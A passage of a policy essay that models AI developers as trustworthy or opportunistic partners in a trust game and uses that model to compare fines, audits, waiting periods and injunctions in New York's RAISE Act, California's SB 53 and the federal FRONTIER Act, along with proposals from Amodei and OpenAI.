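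| Bad types that would break it on purpose | 5% risk of a careless breach | 20% risk of a careless breach |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6% | 18% |
| One in twenty | 25% | 36% |
| None | 40% | 40% |

If opportunists are waiting for higher stakes, then, an early breach says almost as little about a developer's type as a clean record does.

A waiting opportunist may even be more careful than a good type. It could copy the good type and cooperate forever, but it expects to gain more by defecting later, so it has more to lose if the relationship ends early. Suppose the risk of a careless breach on each promise is 5% for a good type and 2% for a bad type that is waiting. One breach then raises the chance that the developer is good from 40% to about 63%, while twenty kept promises lower it to 26%. This reversal would disappear if good developers took extra care because they wanted to prevent harm as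 well as protect their business.

Investigators can help tell an accident from a deliberate breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary on a federal AI bill, describes how American aviation does this. People who promptly report a near miss are almost always immune from discipline, and a separate agency that can demand documents investigates crashes. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers less reason to hide honest mistakes.

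### How well the model fits a company

The trust game assumes that a partner's type never changes. But a company can get a new chief executive, take on new investors or list on the stock market, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the short length of Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period to pressure from investors. Two months before the listing, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argued against letting the industry police itself, whether or not Amodei's concern was genuine, because money shapes how new technologies develop.

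Suppose one good developer in ten turns bad each year and none turns back. A developer that is certainly good today then has a 59% chance of still being good in five years. If the newly bad developers wait, their records will not show the change.

A listing could also make a company less patient. If its owners discount the future at 20% a year instead of 10%, the line between good and bad types falls from about 10 to about 5, so a developer with x = 8 turns from good to bad. Bad types also become less willing to wait, so some would breach earlier. Because changes of ownership are public, observers can give less weight to promises that a company kept under its previous owners.

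Developers can also rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. If every bad developer would do this, a record of compliance doesn't help distinguish good developers from bad ones, but a record of revisions might. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of bad developers and 40% of good ones would weaken a promise shortly before it became hard to keep. An observer who initially saw a 40% chance that a developer was good would lower that estimate to 25% if the developer weakened the promise and raise it to 67% if the developer left it alone. In practice, the observer would have to judge how often honest developers have sound reasons to revise.

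Hidden breaches also make a clean record less informative. If half of the bad types have already defected but outsiders notice only a quarter of those breaches, the chance that a developer with no known breach is good rises from 40% to only 43%. It would rise to 57% if outsiders noticed every breach. Better monitoring therefore makes future records more informative, but it can't do the same for an old record if nobody was checking at the time.

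Rivals complicate the model because they change what a developer gains by defecting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. A developer that is a good type while it has a comfortable lead may become a bad type once a rival catches up. One rival's breakthrough could also tempt several other developers to defect at once, so the clean records of five companies justify less confidence than five independent records would.

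Competition can also reward safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice partly to seem a good fit for the job. If the effect is real, it raises Δ, the benefit of cooperating, and so turns some bad types into good ones. It will keep doing so only if it grows as fast as the gain from defecting.

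Finally, a company may not know how it will act. Its leaders may sincerely expect to pause, then find that they are unwilling to. Its record of keeping small promises is poor evidence about large ones, because it has not yet faced a strong temptation. An early, expensive commitment tests such a company better than it tests a schemer, which might keep the commitment only to preserve the public's trust for later. The test would also help the company's leaders learn how they respond to temptation.

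These objections are reasons not to treat a company as having one fixed x. None of them undermines the inference that keeping promises that require little sacrifice is weak evidence of willingness to keep promises that require a lot, and most of them strengthen it.

### Ways to change the waiting condition

A bad type waits to defect when the stakes grow faster than its growth limit. With the earlier values of Δ = 1 and r = 0.1, that limit is 3.1% a period for x = 15. A remedy for waiting can change how fast the stakes grow, the gain x, or the chance that the public notices a breach.

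Slowing AI progress is the most direct way to change how fast the gain from defecting grows, but a modest slowdown will not make bad types reveal themselves. Suppose each generation of models raises the gain by half. If a developer produces four generations a year, the gain grows about fivefold in a year. With only two generations a year, it would still more than double, and every bad type would still wait. The slowdown would still be worth wanting because it would give researchers more time to develop safeguards and governments more time to prepare.

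Bringing costly steps forward narrows the gap between current and later stakes. Suppose a developer with x = 15 faces stakes of 0.2 now, 1 in the next period, and then nothing. It will wait until the second period to defect. If regulators require some safeguards earlier, making the stakes 0.6 in both periods, it will defect in the first. The public then learns the truth a period sooner and loses 0.6c instead of c. For example, a rule could require protection against theft of a model's weights before training begins rather than before release. But good developers would also have to pay for safeguards earlier, including some that turn out to be unnecessary.

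Outside verification makes breaches easier to notice. The earlier example implies that developers with gains (x) between 5.75 and 10.51 become good types if the public notices every betrayal instead of half of them. But a developer with x = 15 remains bad and becomes more willing to wait, so verification works best together with something that lowers x.

One way to lower x is to reduce the gain from defecting. If every rival has to observe the same waiting period, a developer that obeys the rule does not fall behind. Courts or regulators can also take the gain away afterwards by ordering a developer to withdraw a model it released without the promised safeguards. The developer loses more from such an order when the model is more valuable, so the penalty rises automatically with the stakes.

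Developers could also hand over a deposit and lose it if they break a promise. If the developer receives the interest, a deposit works like a fine, except that the public can collect it without a long lawsuit and even if the company has gone bankrupt. How a deposit affects when a developer would break a promise depends on whether its size is fixed.

### Why a fixed fine encourages delay

Suppose a developer that breaks a promise pays a fine F, whatever the stakes. Waiting one period is then better than defecting now when

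αΔ + δ(α′x − F) > αx − F,

which rearranges to

α′/α > (x − Δ)/(δx) − (1 − δ)F/(δαx).

The fine lowers the growth limit because a developer that waits still pays the fine later. It lowers the limit most at low stakes, where the fine is large compared with the gain.

A fine proportional to the stakes, by contrast, lowers x. If the developer pays φ for each unit of stakes, it keeps α(x − φ) when it defects. The table gives the growth limits of a developer with x = 15 under four rules.

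| Stakes | No fine | Fixed fine of 3 | Fine of 3 per unit of stakes | Fine of 5 per unit of stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.1% | −5.3% | 1.3% | −0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | −1.1% | 1.3% | −0.5% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | −0.5% |

At full stakes, defecting brings the developer 15 and cooperating forever is worth 10.51, so a fine must be at least 4.5 to deter defection. The fixed fine of 3 is too small at full stakes but deters defection at any constant stakes below about 0.67, so it makes a bad developer behave like a good one until the stakes are high.

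Suppose the stakes start at 0.25 and grow by 2% a period, reaching 1 after 70 periods. Without a fine, the developer defects at once and gains 3.75. With the fixed fine, it waits for the peak, where it gains 15 and still pays 3. The public then loses four times as much as it would have if the developer had defected at the start.

A proportional fine of 3 per unit is also too small. It lowers x only to 12, which would make the developer in this example wait. A fine of 5 per unit lowers x to 10 and turns the developer into a good type at every level of stakes.

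A fixed fine of 5 would also be enough as long as the stakes never rose above 1. If they later reached 2, the fine would have to be about 9. Legislators who choose a fixed amount need to know how high the stakes will go, whereas a proportional rate that works at low stakes also works at high ones. If regulators catch only one breach in five, either kind of fine has to be about five times as large to take away the same expected amount.

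### What the state laws add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies in full to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists all the violations, which include failing to report an incident or to follow the developer's own framework. The governor and legislative leaders agreed to lower the penalties when the governor signed the original act, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

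For a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, a new model that raised revenue by 10% would bring in about $1 million a week. The largest fine for a first violation would therefore cancel the gain from releasing the model a week too early. For Anthropic, that week would be worth $90 million, and the fine would take away only about 1% of it.

The penalty is therefore a fixed fine of the kind that encourages delay. A court can reduce it for a minor violation but cannot raise it above the cap for a very profitable one, although a prosecutor might find several violations in the same conduct. The higher cap for later violations is another small reason to wait, since a developer that commits a minor breach first may have to pay $3 million instead of $1 million for a major one.

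Sums this small will probably have little effect on a large developer's timing. The law may matter more because it makes breaking a voluntary framework illegal. A developer that is publicly sued could lose customers, staff and the trust of other governments, and those losses may grow with the company. But the law works only if somebody discovers the breach and the developer has not already rewritten the promise. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less.

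California's SB 53 has the same weakness. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* penalises large developers that fail to publish or transmit required documents, and the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Yet the legislature, in its statement of intent in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), calls for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". New York's lawmakers used the same words in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but both states set fixed maximum fines.

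Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as the bill's main distinguishing feature. The audits should make breaches harder to hide, which larger fines alone would not do.

A cap of 1% of yearly revenue would come much closer to a proportional fine. The cap would be $5 million for the smallest developer covered by New York's law and about $460 million for Anthropic. For each developer, that equals the gain from releasing the model in the example about five weeks early. If regulators caught one breach in five, the expected fine would still offset one week's gain. But a developer that secretly used a new model to speed up its research might gain a decisive lead long before its revenue, and therefore the cap, had risen.

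### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) describes how each would work.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, rather than at release. This would impose a small burden earlier. Evaluators working inside developers, much as examiners work inside banks, could notice hidden breaches and tell the public whether a developer had weakened a safeguard for a good reason.

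The speed limit would stop developers from using a new frontier model to improve the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the speed limit.

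Even with the longer wait, the stakes would grow too fast to expose a patient opportunist. Developers would also have to promise not to use their models during the wait, and one that secretly broke this promise could gain up to three months on its rivals. That head start would be worth more with each generation, so the penalty for taking it would have to grow too.

The power to block training and deployment is the part of the plan that best meets the waiting condition. If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, a government agency could stop the developer from going further, even if no disaster was imminent. This would give the public back some of the control that the trusting side has in Hua and Watson's game, where that side chooses the stakes. A bad developer would gain little by waiting if it had to put the safeguards in place before it could reach the next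 level.

The plan then works only if evaluators can measure whether safeguards are adequate and the agency is willing to refuse permission when a refusal is very expensive. A government that fears falling behind another country has its own reason to relax the rules as the stakes rise. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, which would make quiet exceptions harder.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Damages rise with the harm done, so liability comes closer to a proportional fine than any of the state penalties does. But a company pays only if harm occurs and a court finds it liable, and it cannot pay more than it owns, which the damage from a catastrophe could easily exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

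On the same day, OpenAI published a rival proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles: the limits would evolve over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

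Requiring proof in advance would rightly place the burden on developers before they cross a threshold. But Parekh points out that OpenAI names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Without those, a developer would still gain just as much by crossing a threshold early. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill already in Congress, has more detailed penalties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

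The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly independent audit. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, with every day counted as a separate violation. A week's breach could cost up to $7 million, or about 8% of the $90 million that Anthropic might gain from releasing a week early. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the same fine would be about seven times the gain. Because the daily fine grows with the length of a breach but not with its value, large developers would still have a reason to save a breach for when it is most profitable.

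The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply. This is the greater threat to a large developer, because an order to keep a model off the market until the promised safeguards are ready would take away whatever the developer was earning from the breach.

The bill only partly limits how developers can revise their frameworks. A developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days after making a major change, but it could still weaken a promise before the promise became hard to keep. However, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework, which developers could not revise.

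Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a fixed limit on risk, this standard could allow models to become more dangerous as they become more useful.

Under the bill's strongest power, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. A week's fines for one violation could reach $70 million, close to the $90 million gain in the example, and the company could not repay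 executives for everything they stood to lose if prosecuted.

This power would apply only when a catastrophe was close. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Amodei's thresholds would apply earlier, before a developer had a model that made defection worthwhile.

The bill is also weak on detection outside the largest companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the verifiers' duty to report an imminent risk would cover about five developers, and notes that the bill does not protect whistleblowers or give the new office power to demand documents. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office will be unprepared and underpowered.

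The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its daily fines and injunctions would probably deter more than New York's or California's penalties do. But if federal enforcement proved weak, states could not compensate with stronger rules in these areas. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.
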